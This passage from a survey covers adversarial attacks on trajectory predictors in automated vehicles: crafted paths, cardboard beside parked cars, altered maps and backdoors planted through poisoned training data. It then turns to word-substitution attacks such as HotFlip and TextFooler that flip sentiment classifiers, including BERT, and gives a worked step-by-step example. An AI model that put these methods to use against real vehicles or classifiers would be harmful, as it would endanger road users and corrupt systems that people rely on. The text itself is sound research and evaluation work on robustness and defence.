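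Cao and colleagues then connected the predictor to a planner and counted crashes in 150 simulated scenes. A rule-based planner that keeps to the middle of its lane crashed in 26 scenes when it followed one six-second plan to the end. It crashed in 12 in a closed-loop test, where it replanned every half second and the attack targeted six forecasts in a row. A more flexible planner, which samples many paths and optimises its motion along them, had 10 crashes without replanning and 7 with it, but it left the road in 43 and 23 scenes respectively.

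Replanning helped, but it did not prevent the crashes. It is less clear how many of them the attack caused, because the team gives no crash count for the same planners without an attack. The other cars also replayed their recorded movements and could not react. In one illustrated case, a false forecast makes the automated vehicle stop and another car runs into it from behind, though a human driver in that car might have braked.

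### Joining the crafted path to the real one

*SA-Attack* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that AdvDO's paths drift from the original, which can leave an abrupt change where the crafted path meets the car's real future. Its attack first looks for harmful positions within one metre of the recorded ones, ignoring physics. It then adds the first real future position to the end of this path and has a simulated driver follow it. At each step the driver steers towards a point about two seconds ahead, and a limit on how fast the curvature can change keeps the path smooth. As the real future position comes into range, the driver steers towards it.

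On nuScenes and Apolloscape, the method raised ADE by 120% and FDE by 82% on average. The crafted paths never required more than 1.8 m/s² of acceleration, while about 10% of the paths from the older search required more than 6 m/s², which Yin and colleagues regard as the usual maximum for an ordinary car. But the method samples the new path at equal intervals, which suggests a nearly constant speed. If a car was braking in the recording and now appears to drive steadily, it is reasonable for the predictor to place it further ahead, and some of the added error may come from that.

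### When the "wrong" forecast is right

Even if the altered path passes through one real future position, the rest of the manoeuvre may no longer be possible. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) use a left turn as an example in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models via Future State Perturbation*. A driver intends to turn left in front of an oncoming automated vehicle and wants it to predict that the car will not turn. An attack that changes only the car's past path can make it look as if the car will drive straight on, for example by making it approach too fast to turn. The car then has to drive straight on, so the forecast is correct and the attack has failed. ADE is still large because it compares the forecast with the turn in the recording.

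Their attack therefore alters the past and the future together, using nearly the same vehicle model as AdvDO. The predictor receives only the altered past. The altered future must continue from that past and stay close to the recorded manoeuvre, which shows that the car could still complete the turn. The attack may change each acceleration by at most 2 m/s² and each curvature by at most 0.05 per metre. The total curvature may not exceed 0.2 per metre, which corresponds to a turn with a radius of five metres.

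To keep the path close to the recording, the attack adds a penalty for each position at distance D from where it should be:

$$-\ln(0.9 - D)$$

The penalty is 0.22 at 10 centimetres and 4.6 at 89 centimetres, and it grows without bound as the distance D approaches 90 centimetres. Like the one-metre cap in the older search, this limit is meant to keep the car in its lane. If a step of the search would exceed the limit, the attack halves the step until it no longer does. For the past, D can be the distance from the car's recorded position at the same moment. For the future, D is the distance from the nearest point on the recorded path, so the car may be ahead of or behind its recorded timing but has to follow roughly the same line through the turn.

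Schumann and colleagues tested this on Trajectron++ with 1,024 left turns made by 16 people in a driving simulator. The model used 1.2 seconds of past movement to predict the next 1.2 seconds. It made each prediction when the oncoming vehicle could only just stop before the intersection. The table shows attacks that maximise ADE and compare past positions at the same moment.

| What the attacker changes | ADE | Largest shift of an observed position, on average | Average acceleration |
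|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 m | none | 0.5 m/s² |
| Past positions, no physical limits | 4.045 m | 0.77 m | 53 m/s² |
| Past positions, search with dataset limits | 3.073 m | 0.71 m | 49 m/s² |
| Past controls | 1.030 m | 0.84 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Past and future controls | 0.250 m | 0.15 m | 0.9 m/s² |

The position-shifting attacks require an average acceleration of about five times gravity, which no ordinary car can produce. Altering the car's controls instead of its positions cuts the average displacement error (ADE) to about one metre. Requiring that the car can still make its turn cuts the ADE to 25 centimetres, roughly twice the normal error. This requirement also means the observed positions move much less, because a car that must finish its turn has little freedom in how it approaches.

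The constraints allow a worse result than the 25 centimetres. When the attack maximised FDE under the same constraints, ADE reached 0.581 metres, so the search for the highest ADE had missed more harmful paths. However, the team still measure error against the recorded future rather than the altered one, which may run early or late and lie to one side of the recorded path. Part of a rise of 13.5 centimetres could therefore reflect a real change in where the car was going.

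Three of the same researchers co-wrote *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, which applies this attack to two predictors and two datasets. The datasets are the left-turn data and rounD, a set of drone recordings of German roundabouts, where the attacking car tries to enter in front of the automated vehicle. Before any defence, the ADE values in metres were as follows.

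| Predictor and dataset | No attack | Limit 0.25 m | Limit 0.5 m | Limit 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, left turns | 0.473 | 0.663 | 0.844 | 2.057 |
| ADAPT, left turns | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.262 | 2.952 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.116 | 4.989 | 5.562 | 6.335 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.654 | 0.747 |

With the tightest limit, the error on roundabout data rose by 22% for ADAPT and to 43 times its normal value for Trajectron++. The paper does not explain this gap. The results show that the small effect in the first left-turn test was not typical, and that a result for one predictor on one dataset is a poor guide to results for other predictors or datasets.

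### A collision that the forecast misses

Most attacks that involve collisions are meant to make the predictor forecast a collision that will not happen, so that the automated vehicle brakes unnecessarily. This hardly worked in the left-turn tests, where the average share of forecasts containing a collision rose from 1.5% to about 2%, and did not rise at all with the older search.

Schumann and colleagues also propose the reverse, a false-negative collision attack. The attacker's car actually heads for the automated vehicle while the forecast remains as harmless as before. If $\tilde{s}_t$ is the car's altered future position, $e_t$ the automated vehicle's position, and $p_t$ and $\tilde{p}_t$ the average forecasts from the original and the altered past, the attack minimises

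$$\min_t \lVert \tilde{s}_t - e_t \rVert \; + \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \tilde{p}_t - p_t \rVert$$

The left-hand term brings the two vehicles together at some moment, and the sum keeps the forecast where it was. When the attack changed the controls, 72.3% of the altered futures ended in a collision, assuming that the automated vehicle did not react, but only 1.8% of the forecasts contained one. The observed positions moved by at most 5 to 7 centimetres on average. The position-shifting attacks caused collisions in 71% to 74% of cases, but again on paths that no car could drive.

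This is potentially much more dangerous than needless braking, since the automated vehicle would have at most 1.2 seconds to respond. But the result is doubtful evidence of a weakness in the predictor. In these runs, the altered future only had to respect the limits on the controls, not stay near the recorded path. Over 1.2 seconds, a change of 2 m/s² in acceleration moves a car by 1.4 metres, and steering can move it further. A driver could therefore approach almost exactly as in the recording and swerve into the other vehicle after the forecast, which a model given only the past has little chance of predicting.

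The ADE of 0.105 to 0.123 metres, close to the normal 0.115, doesn't show whether the crafted past causes the collisions either, because it compares the forecast with the harmless recorded future. A useful control would leave the past unaltered and change only the future. If collisions were just as common, the crafted past would have contributed nothing to them. The team do not report this test.

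### Which earlier results hold up

The best evidence that the vulnerability is real comes from the version of AdvDO that keeps the car's current state unchanged. At the moment of the forecast, the car has the same position, speed and heading as in the recording, so it can still drive its recorded future. The rise in ADE of 15% to 32% therefore cannot be explained by the recorded future being out of reach.

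The other version raised ADE by 70% to 85%, but this result is harder to interpret. Gibson, Babazadeh and colleagues (2024) found in *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars* that Trajectron++ and AgentFormer are sensitive almost entirely to changes in the most recent position and velocity, so an attack that can alter these has much more influence over the forecast. But a car with a different speed and heading will often end up somewhere else, and a good predictor should take that into account. Nobody has yet measured how much of the added error is the predictor's mistake and how much is a correct response to the changed motion.

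The average rise of 167% that Zhang and colleagues reported needs remeasuring for the same reason, but it would be wrong to scale it down by the ratio found in the left-turn test. The left-turn data include several crashes, so the limits that the older search took from them were very loose. Positions in those data are also only a tenth of a second apart, so moving one by half a metre while its neighbours stay in place requires an acceleration of 100 m/s². With positions half a second apart, as in nuScenes and Apolloscape, the same shift requires 4 m/s². Cao and colleagues found that 9% to 14% of the older search's paths on nuScenes exceeded a realistic curvature limit, so most of those paths may well be drivable. No one has tested whether the recorded future was still reachable from them. The same question applies to the ADE figures of SA-Attack and of *DTP-Attack* (2026), which needs only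 a yes or a no for each query.

The objection applies less to the false lane change that made an automated vehicle brake. A car that has drifted slightly within its lane can normally straighten and stay there, and if it does, the forecast was wrong. The attack also covered three seconds of consecutive forecasts, so the crafted path contains much of what the car did next. Whether a vehicle model can reproduce that path still needs checking, particularly because the Apolloscape limits on acceleration were so loose.

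The pedestrian results also hold up fairly well. Saadatnejad and colleagues counted predicted collisions without using the recorded future, and a person who moves four centimetres to one side can still walk almost anywhere they could before.

Crafted paths still transfer between models when they are kept drivable. Cao and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the rise in error on the second model by the rise on the first. Their measure is stricter than the earlier one because a path with no effect on the second model scores zero. The score was at least 77% between versions of the same predictor with and without a map, and some of the effect also carried over between AgentFormer and Trajectron++.

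The results also support the finding that accuracy on ordinary driving does not guarantee robustness. On the roundabout data, Trajectron++ was more accurate than ADAPT before the constrained attack and far less accurate after it. On the left turns it was more accurate both before and after, so predictors have to be ranked for robustness separately for each kind of traffic. The *STEP* platform of Schumann and colleagues already includes attacks on both positions and controls, along with nine trajectory predictors and twelve datasets.

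## Attacks on predictors through sensors, maps and training data

Misleading a predictor by driving a crafted path is difficult and risky. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on automated vehicles, identifies the precision required as the main obstacle. The path also depends on the automated vehicle travelling at a particular speed, as Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*. And attackers may endanger themselves, according to Zheng, Ying and colleagues (2023) in *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*.

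A predictor also depends on sensor measurements, its training data and often a map. An attacker who tampers with measurements or maps does not change how the other car really moves, so the results are easier to interpret than many crafted-path results, where it is unclear whether the recorded future is still the right answer. For example, if a car stays parked and the predictor forecasts that it will pull out, the forecast is wrong.

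### Cardboard beside a parked car

Many automated vehicles carry a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the surroundings as a cloud of points. A detector draws a box around each object in the cloud, with a position, a size and a heading. A tracker links the boxes from successive scans into the path that the predictor receives. Objects placed close to a car add points to the cloud, so the car's box may shift or turn, and a parked car can seem to move.

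Lou and colleagues use this to make an automated vehicle forecast that a parked car will pull out in front of it. In a first trial, placing two pieces of cardboard at random produced a false but harmless forecast, which pointed away from the vehicle. A trial-and-error search then found positions for which the forecast crossed the vehicle's planned path. The same positions no longer worked when the vehicle drove past faster.

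The vehicle's speed affects the attack because the predictor uses several successive scans, and a faster vehicle takes the earlier ones from different places. The team therefore focused the attack on one fixed point on the road, where the scanner's view is the same at any speed. This works because predictors react most to the newest state. When the team perturbed only the latest of five states, the average distance between the car's forecast path and the vehicle's planned path fell from 6.3 to 2.7 metres for Trajectron++ and to 3.9 metres for AgentFormer. Perturbing any one of AgentFormer's three oldest states reduced the distance only to 5.8 or 5.9 metres.

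The attack has two stages. The first looks for a harmful error d in the parked car's apparent position and heading at the fixed point. If P(v, d) is the forecast for the parked car when the automated vehicle drives at speed v, and E(v) is the vehicle's planned path, the attack minimises their distance, averaged over a range of speeds:

$$\min_{d}\; \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\lVert P(v,d) - E(v)\rVert\big]$$

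The search uses projected gradient descent (PGD), with a penalty that keeps d close to errors that objects can really cause. The team estimate these errors by trying different object positions and recording how the box changes. Most positions move the box by less than a metre, and some nearly reverse its heading. The second stage looks for object positions that produce one of the harmful errors, first among the positions already tried and then close to them.

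In tests on 100 nuScenes scenes with simulated objects, the parked car's forecast path crossed the automated vehicle's planned path in 63% of cases when the attack could query the driving software 2,000 times. The paper calls this a "collision rate", although no vehicle collided with anything. When a weaker version of the attack used 100 queries, more than half of 400 plans changed to a sudden brake, a sudden acceleration or a lane change, which is a more direct measure of harm.

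Lou and colleagues assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the vehicle's detection, tracking and prediction models, perhaps from an identical car or because the software is open source. The attacker doesn't need the vehicle's live sensor data, but has to drive past the parked car beforehand with a similar scanner. When the team computed the positions for Trajectron++ but the vehicle used AgentFormer, the collision rate reached 31% with 500 queries.

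For the road trials, the team drove a test car with a roof-mounted LiDAR past a parked Tesla with two A3-sized pieces of cardboard beside it. They chose the cardboard positions using a drive at 5 km/h, and counted a trial as a success if the planned path changed by more than one metre on average.

| Condition | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Parked car on the left, 5 km/h | 5 of 5 |
| Parked car on the left, 10 km/h | 4 of 5 |
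| Parked car on the right, 5 km/h | 4 of 5 |
| Parked car on the right, 10 km/h | 5 of 5 |
| Cardboard at random positions, either side | 0 of 5 on each side |
| Cardboard 0.1 m from its computed position | 3 of 5 |
| Cardboard 0.3 m from its computed position | 1 of 5 |
| Test car 1 m further left | 2 of 5 |
| Test car 1 m further right | 3 of 5 |

The attack succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, while random positions never succeeded, which shows that the effect survives real sensor noise. However, the trials were run at 10 km/h, a speed at which a car can stop in about half a metre, so they are weak evidence of the danger at normal road speeds. The team also fed the recorded scans into the driving software after each drive, so they measured changes to its plan, not actual braking. The effect fades once the vehicle has passed the chosen point, because the false state is then no longer the newest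 one.

The team built a check based on the fact that a parked car can't turn around between two scans. It flagged 44.5% of 400 attacked scenes, while PercepGuard, an existing consistency check, flagged 1%. Replacing the suspect states lowered the collision rate from 40% to 25%. Retraining the predictor on attacked inputs lowered the rate to 35%, and adding randomness to the detector lowered it to 18% but slowed the software considerably.

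Some experimental vehicles exchange sensor data with one another, which would allow an attack without physical objects. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes a scenario in which the attacker sends false data that shift the apparent position of a car beside the victim, making it seem to change lanes, and the victim brakes hard. The attacker does not know the victim's predictor, so the shift is computed using a substitute predictor.

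### Altered maps

Maps help a predictor because drivers mostly follow lanes. Trajectron++ and AgentFormer receive the map as an image, with separate layers for features such as lane dividers and crossings. PGP and LaPred receive lists of points along each lane. Zheng and colleagues attacked the map inputs of all four on nuScenes without changing any car's movement.

The attacks on image maps either changed every pixel by up to 3% of its range or flipped at most 50 pixels of a 100-by-100 map between 0 and 1. Flipping pixels is more realistic, since map files usually store only zeros and ones. The attacks on PGP and LaPred shifted the lane points by up to one unit in either coordinate. The table gives the average displacement error (ADE) in metres for the closest of ten forecasts.

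| Predictor | No attack | White-box, small changes | White-box, flipped pixels | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 2.37 | 4.43 | 3.45 | 2.71 |
| AgentFormer | 1.45 | 2.59 | 2.31 | 1.70 |
| PGP | 0.94 | 1.61 | not applicable | 1.26 |
| LaPred | 1.22 | 1.73 | not applicable | 1.41 |

The team report that error, averaged over the types of attack, rose by between 29% (for LaPred's ADE) and 110% (for PGP's final displacement error, or FDE). The effects of individual attacks ranged more widely, from a 14% rise in ADE for the black-box attack on Trajectron++ to a 131% rise in FDE for the white-box attack on PGP. In one example, Trajectron++ correctly predicts a car's left turn with the true map, but predicts a turn in the wrong direction with the altered one.

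An attacker would have to alter the map on the server from which the vehicle downloads it, and would need either the predictor's parameters or a way to query it. Zheng and colleagues compute a separate map change for each car at each moment, using that car's recorded past and future. But a real attacker would have to alter the map before knowing what traffic would pass, and one change would have to work for all of it. The experiments do not test this, so the figures probably overstate what an altered map could do on the road.

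Image maps were also easy to clean. A filter that removes details smaller than three pixels across kept the rise in error below 5%. Smoothing the lane points helped less: PGP's FDE was 2.36 metres with smoothing, 3.05 without it and 1.23 without an attack. The team report no attack adapted to the filter, whereas adapting the pedestrian attack to smoothing restored part of its effect.

Some newer driving systems build the map from their own sensors while driving, so an attacker may not need the server. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that such mapping models tend to draw both sides of a road alike, even where they differ. Its attacks exploit this by blinding the sensors from one position or showing them a computed pattern, and can erase a turn from the map or make it appear too close. *TwinIR* (2026) found that these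 attacks can fail when the untouched side of the road still gives the model the correct shape. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) explains that predictors use the lanes to decide which future paths are plausible, so a false turn could mislead them too.

Unfamiliar roads can cause errors even without an attacker. *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2021) changed the road layout in benchmark scenes, within physical limits. More than 60% of the scenes could be changed so that predictors forecast a car leaving the road, which they had not done on the original scenes. The team found real roads like the altered ones. Training on the altered scenes reduced off-road forecasts by 30% to 40%.

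### From a map error to a sudden stop

Gibson and colleagues compared how changes to the map and to other inputs affect Trajectron++ and AgentFormer. They perturbed each input by half its range in the data, or 40 metres for positions. Both models were extremely sensitive to the latest position and velocity, largely because of how they are built. Trajectron++ starts its motion model from those values, and AgentFormer uses them to place its forecast on the road, so an error in them can displace the entire forecast. When the team kept the starting values of Trajectron++'s motion model correct, perturbing the map had slightly more effect than perturbing the observed movement, with a median rise in error of 85.5% for the map and 83.4% for the movement.

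Much smaller map changes also raised the error. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 per pixel raised the median error by about 17% in both models, and a change of 0.1 raised it by 162% in Trajectron++ and 112% in AgentFormer. In two selected examples, a change of 0.025, which the team call undetectable, raised the ADE of Trajectron++ from 1.34 to 4.79 metres and that of AgentFormer from 0.10 to 1.04 metres. Tiny changes per pixel can add up because a map image has so many pixels.

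The team then tested how a prediction error affects a planner, using one recorded scene in which an automated vehicle follows another car at 17.6 m/s (63 km/h). The planner searches for positions close to the goal that are on the road and at least 15 metres from each forecast position of the car ahead. With the correct map, Trajectron++ forecasts that the car ahead will keep moving, and the automated vehicle plans to continue at its previous speed. With the altered map, the forecast positions bunch together, the ADE rises from 1.97 to 26.52 metres, and the vehicle plans to stay where it is for three steps. Setting the latest velocity to zero also causes the vehicle to plan a stop.

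The map change that produced this result was 20 per pixel, which is 800 times the "undetectable" change and far outside the valid range. Software that checked the map's values would reject it, so the result is weaker than it first appears. No one has tested whether a small map change can also stop the vehicle.

The planned stop is also physically impossible. The planner limits how far the vehicle may move in one step but not how quickly it may slow down, so its plan takes the vehicle from 17.6 m/s to a standstill at once. The control software would have to turn that plan into braking. At 8 m/s², close to the most that ordinary tyres allow on a dry road, the vehicle would need 2.2 seconds and about 19 metres to stop. A correct new forecast during that time could end the braking early. Gibson and colleagues did not simulate the control software or the later plans.

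### Backdoors in the training data

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data. The attacker alters some of the examples to pair a chosen pattern, the trigger, with a chosen wrong answer. The trained model works normally unless the trigger appears. The attacker has to alter the data before training and then produce the trigger on the road, but needs no access to the finished model.

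*Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) uses another driver's manoeuvre as the trigger. The team altered nuScenes scenes so that whenever one car braked at a set position, a second car, the target, either braked or turned right. They then trained a predictor called Autobot on the data. The trigger worked even when the braking car was behind the target, where its braking gives the target no reason to react.

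With 5% of the training scenes altered, about 1,600, the trigger raised the average error from 3.5 metres to 6.7 metres for the false braking and to 4.6 metres for the false turn. On ordinary scenes the error rose by less than a metre. Simpler triggers worked less well. If the trigger is just a car at a certain position, ordinary traffic contains many examples of it without the false response, which makes the link harder to learn. Other drivers could also set off such a trigger by accident.

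A suspicious developer might spot a car that brakes for no reason in the training data. Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, hide the tampering by bending the road in the altered scenes so that the false path seems to follow it. The trigger is a slightly altered path of a nearby car, and it does not appear openly in the training data. Instead, the attack adjusts the bends to minimise

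$$A = 1 - \frac{g_{\text{train}} \cdot g_{\text{attack}}}{\lVert g_{\text{train}} \rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{attack}} \rVert}$$

Here $g_{\text{train}}$ is the gradient that the altered scenes produce in normal training, and $g_{\text{attack}}$ is the gradient that would teach the model the false response to the trigger. $A$ is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. When they do, training on the altered scenes, which look harmless, changes the model much as training on the trigger would.

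The team altered 5% of the training data and attacked six predictors on nuScenes and Argoverse, another driving dataset. The attacker never used the same model as the victim. An attack counted as successful if the trigger made the tampered model's error more than one metre larger than a clean model's error on the same input. This comparison isolates the backdoor's effect well, because the altered path may mislead a clean model too. Between 74% and 91% of attacks succeeded when error was measured by ADE. However, a success shows only that the error grew, not that the forecast matched the path the attacker wanted.

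How well the backdoor stays hidden depends on the models involved. In one test of the predictor HiVT, the ADE on ordinary scenes rose only from 0.66 to 0.75 metres, while the trigger raised it to 3.67 metres. In one case with the predictor TNT, the error on ordinary scenes more than doubled, from 0.95 to 2.09 metres, which a developer would notice if they compared the model with a clean one.

Neither study found a reliable defence. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues limited unusually large gradients during training and added noise to them, but this lowered the attack's success rate by only 3 to 5 percentage points. Messaoud and colleagues checked for paths that leave the road. With 10% of the training data altered, the share of such paths rose from 5% to 9% for the false turn, but it did not rise for the false braking, which follows the road. Hiding parts of the observed traffic during training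 weakened the backdoor when the attacker had altered 10% of the data, but had much less effect at 30%.

Messaoud and colleagues consider clustering more promising. They grouped similar future paths and calculated how many a person would have to inspect in each group to have a 99% chance of seeing a planted one. The total was below 200 out of 9,041, even with 5% of the scenes altered. But a random sample can do as well, since the chance that n randomly chosen scenes include no altered one is $0.95^n$, which falls below 1% at n = 90. Recognising an altered scene on sight is harder, and the bent roads of the other attack are meant to prevent it.

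An attacker may be able to reach the training data through the vehicles. In federated learning, many vehicles train on their own data and share only model updates, and *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a backdoor in path prediction trained this way. *BadDreamer* (2026) plants a backdoor in a video world model, which predicts how the whole scene in front of the vehicle will develop. Altering at most 5% of the training examples teaches the model to omit a delivery rider in a yellow helmet from its predictions. The rider triggered the backdoor in 92.5% of cases, and in 86.2% the error affected the vehicle's planned path. A similar rider in blue also had this effect in 24.6% of cases, so the backdoor may activate without any action by the attacker.

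### Datasets, simulators and vehicles

These attacks have been tested on recorded data, in simulators and on real vehicles. Tests on recorded data show only the false forecast or plan. Simulators also show how the vehicle reacts, but with idealised sensors and traffic. Only tests with a real vehicle include real sensor noise and the difficulty of placing objects in the right position.

| How the attacker reaches the predictor | Recorded data | Simulation | Real vehicle |
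|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted driving path | Large errors for many predictors | Baidu Apollo braked in one scenario; other planners crashed in replayed traffic | No test |
| Objects beside a parked car | Forecast crossed the planned path in up to 63% of cases | No test | 18 of 20 slow drives led to a changed plan |
| Altered map file | Average rises in error of 29% to 110% | No closed-loop test; one planned stop after a very large map change | No test |
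| Backdoor in a trajectory predictor | 74% to 91% success in one study, larger errors in the other | No test | No test |

The cardboard attack therefore has the best physical evidence, and *SoK* calls it the first physical demonstration of an attack on prediction. But nobody has yet measured a real vehicle braking or swerving because of a manipulated prediction.

None of these studies reports an attack on a predictor in a vehicle in public use. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024), a review of safety and security testing, states that there were no known poisoning incidents involving automated vehicles in the media or earlier research. An attack might go unrecognised, though, because braking for a falsified forecast looks from outside the vehicle like an ordinary mistake.

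## How word changes flip a sentiment classifier

Attacks on text need a different search from attacks on driving paths, because a small step along the gradient rarely produces a real word. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) faced this problem in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* when attacking a classifier of film reviews. The classifier represents each word as an embedding, a list of 128 numbers, and its dictionary contains only 10,000 words.

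Readers also notice changes to words more easily than changes to pixels. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) point out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that every change to a text is visible. Replacing every word with a close neighbour would also produce sentences that nobody would write. A text attack therefore has to work by changing a few well-chosen words without reversing the text's meaning.

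### From gradients to trial and error

Papernot and colleagues attacked a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and updates an internal summary after each one. Each word is represented by an embedding of 128 numbers. For a given word, the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, which shows whether each number should go up or down to push the classifier toward another label. It searches the dictionary for the word whose embedding differs from the current one in the most similar pattern of ups and downs, and substitutes it. It repeats this with other words until the label changes.

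A search for word changes made the network misclassify all of the roughly 2,000 reviews it had been trained on, after an average of 9 changes per 71-word review. The search did not require the changed text to be grammatical or keep its meaning. It turned "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" into a sentence beginning "Excellent wouldn't rent this one", which the network classified as positive. A reader can still tell that the reviewer dislikes the film, but can also tell that something is wrong with the text.

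HotFlip, the method that changed a news report's topic by altering one letter of "mood", makes fuller use of the gradient. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, describe each position in the text by a list with one entry per letter of the alphabet. The entry for the letter that stands there is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing letter a with letter b changes a's entry from 1 to 0 and b's from 0 to 1, so the loss L rises by approximately

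$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_a}$$

A single gradient computation gives this estimate for every possible replacement at every position. Testing each replacement on the classifier would take almost 14,000 runs for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, which is only roughly true when one character replaces another, so the attack recomputes the gradient after each change. It also keeps the ten most promising altered texts at each stage (a beam search), because the best first change is not always part of the best combination.

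HotFlip fooled a news classifier that processes text letter by letter on more than 90% of texts, even when success required the classifier to assign 90% confidence to the wrong topic. Misspellings work well on such a classifier because it builds an embedding for any string of letters. For example, changing "local" to "loral" gives an embedding close to those of "moral" and "coral".

Changing the label by replacing whole words was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues also attacked a sentiment classifier that reads words, but they allowed only replacements that had a very similar embedding to the original word and were the same part of speech. They left function words such as "the" unchanged. With one or two replacements per text, they found adversarial versions of only 41 film reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. In one, the reviewer calls "Enigma" a good name for a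 film so obtuse and unapproachable. Changing "good" to "terrific" made the classifier label the review positive, although the reviewer is praising only the title.

Alzantot and colleagues dropped the gradient altogether and allowed the attacker to change up to 20% of the words. Their attack is black-box, but the attacker must see the classifier's confidence as well as its label. It uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a group of candidate texts over several generations:

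1. Make 60 copies of the review and change one word in each. To choose the new word, list up to eight near-synonyms, keep the four that best fit the neighbouring words according to a language model, and take the one that most increases the score of the wrong label.
2. Score all 60 texts on the classifier, and stop if any of them receives the wrong label.
3. Otherwise, carry the best text over unchanged. Fill the other places with "children" of two texts, picking parents with higher scores more often. At each position, the child takes the word from one parent or the other at random.
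4. Change one more word in each child, as in step 1, and go back to step 2, for at most 20 generations.

Combining texts lets the attack bring together useful replacements that it found separately. On IMDB film reviews cut to 100 words, it flipped the label 97% of the time and changed an average of 14.7% of the words. Repeating step 1 on a single text, with no group and no children, succeeded only 52% of the time and changed 19% of the words. In one example, a review that complained of "terrible" acting, plot and casting went from 78% negative to 60% positive after five replacements, three of which changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying".

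The genetic attack could change far more words per text, and its test reviews were longer, which gave it more words to choose from. The rise from 2% to 97% therefore does not mean that one classifier was that much weaker than the other. The success rate of a word attack depends heavily on which changes are allowed, just as the success rate of a trajectory attack depends on the limits on the car's shifts.

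### The greedy attack, step by step

The genetic search is slow, because a full run can send the classifier several thousand texts. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) presented in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, is greedy instead. It works on one text, deals with the most influential word first, and never goes back on a replacement. To measure influence, it deletes each word in turn and records how far the score of the correct label falls. If $F_y(X)$ is the score that the classifier gives the correct label y for the text X, the importance of word $w_i$ is

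$$I_i = F_y(X) - F_y(X \text{ without } w_i)$$

If the deletion alone changes the label, the attack adds the rise in the new label's score. With only two labels this makes no difference to the ranking, since those words are at the top anyway. The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. Sort the words by importance and leave out function words.
2. For the most important word left, list up to 50 synonyms, using embeddings that their developers adjusted to bring synonyms together. (In ordinary embeddings, opposites such as "good" and "bad" are often close, because they occur in the same contexts.)
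3. Remove synonyms that are a different part of speech.
4. Put each remaining synonym into the text. Remove those that make the whole text too different from the original, as judged by a separate model that measures how similar two sentences are.
5. Send the remaining versions to the classifier. If any of them flips the label, choose the one most similar to the original text and stop.
6. If none does, keep the version that lowers the correct label's score most, provided that it lowers it at all, and go back to step 2 with the next word.

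Suppose a classifier correctly labels the review "A slow, dull film with a wasted cast" as negative, with a score of 0.94. The review and all the scores in this example are invented.

| Word deleted | Score for "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| wasted | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| slow | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| film | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| cast | 0.93 | 0.01 |

The attack starts with "dull". The list of synonyms contains "dullness", "blunt", "tedious" and "dreary". The grammar filter removes "dullness" because it is a noun, and the sentence filter removes "blunt" because it matches a different sense of "dull". The score is 0.90 with "tedious" and 0.68 with "dreary". Neither flips the label, so the attack keeps "dreary", which has the lower score, and moves on to "wasted".

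Here the sentence filter removes "drunk". "Squandered" lowers the "negative" score to 0.46 and "misused" lowers it to 0.48, so either would flip the label. The attack picks "squandered" because the sentence model gives that sentence a higher similarity score to the original, and the classifier now labels "A slow, dreary film with a squandered cast" as positive. The attack has used 13 queries: one for the original text, eight for the deletions (it tests function words too, before excluding them from replacement) and four for the replacements.

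An attacker who has the model's parameters can find the important words without querying the model after each deletion. In *Breaking BERT*, Subedi, Shah and colleagues (2025) rank the words of a tweet by their gradients and then replace them much as TextFooler does. The filters have to block replacements that change the tweet's opinion. The paper's example is a tweet complaining that clothes are "so expensive" in small sizes, where changing "little" to "petite" keeps the opinion intact but changing "expensive" to "cheap" does not.

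### How far accuracy fell

Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on three classifiers. WordCNN detects patterns in groups of three to five neighbouring words, and WordLSTM is a recurrent network. Google had pretrained the third, a larger language model called BERT, on a large amount of general text before the team trained it on reviews. They used 1,000 texts from each of several datasets. MR contains single sentences from film reviews, about 20 words long, and IMDB contains whole reviews averaging 215 words.

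| Classifier and data | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN, MR | 78.0% | 2.8% | 14.3% | 123 |
| WordLSTM, MR | 80.7% | 3.1% | 14.9% | 126 |
| BERT, MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| WordCNN, IMDB | 89.2% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 524 |
| WordLSTM, IMDB | 89.8% | 0.3% | 5.1% | 666 |
| BERT, IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |

The attack flipped about 87% of BERT's correct predictions on MR and 85% on IMDB. It changed about three words in an average-length MR sentence and about 13 in an IMDB review. In longer texts, the attacker has more words to choose from and so can change a smaller share of them, but the attack takes more queries.

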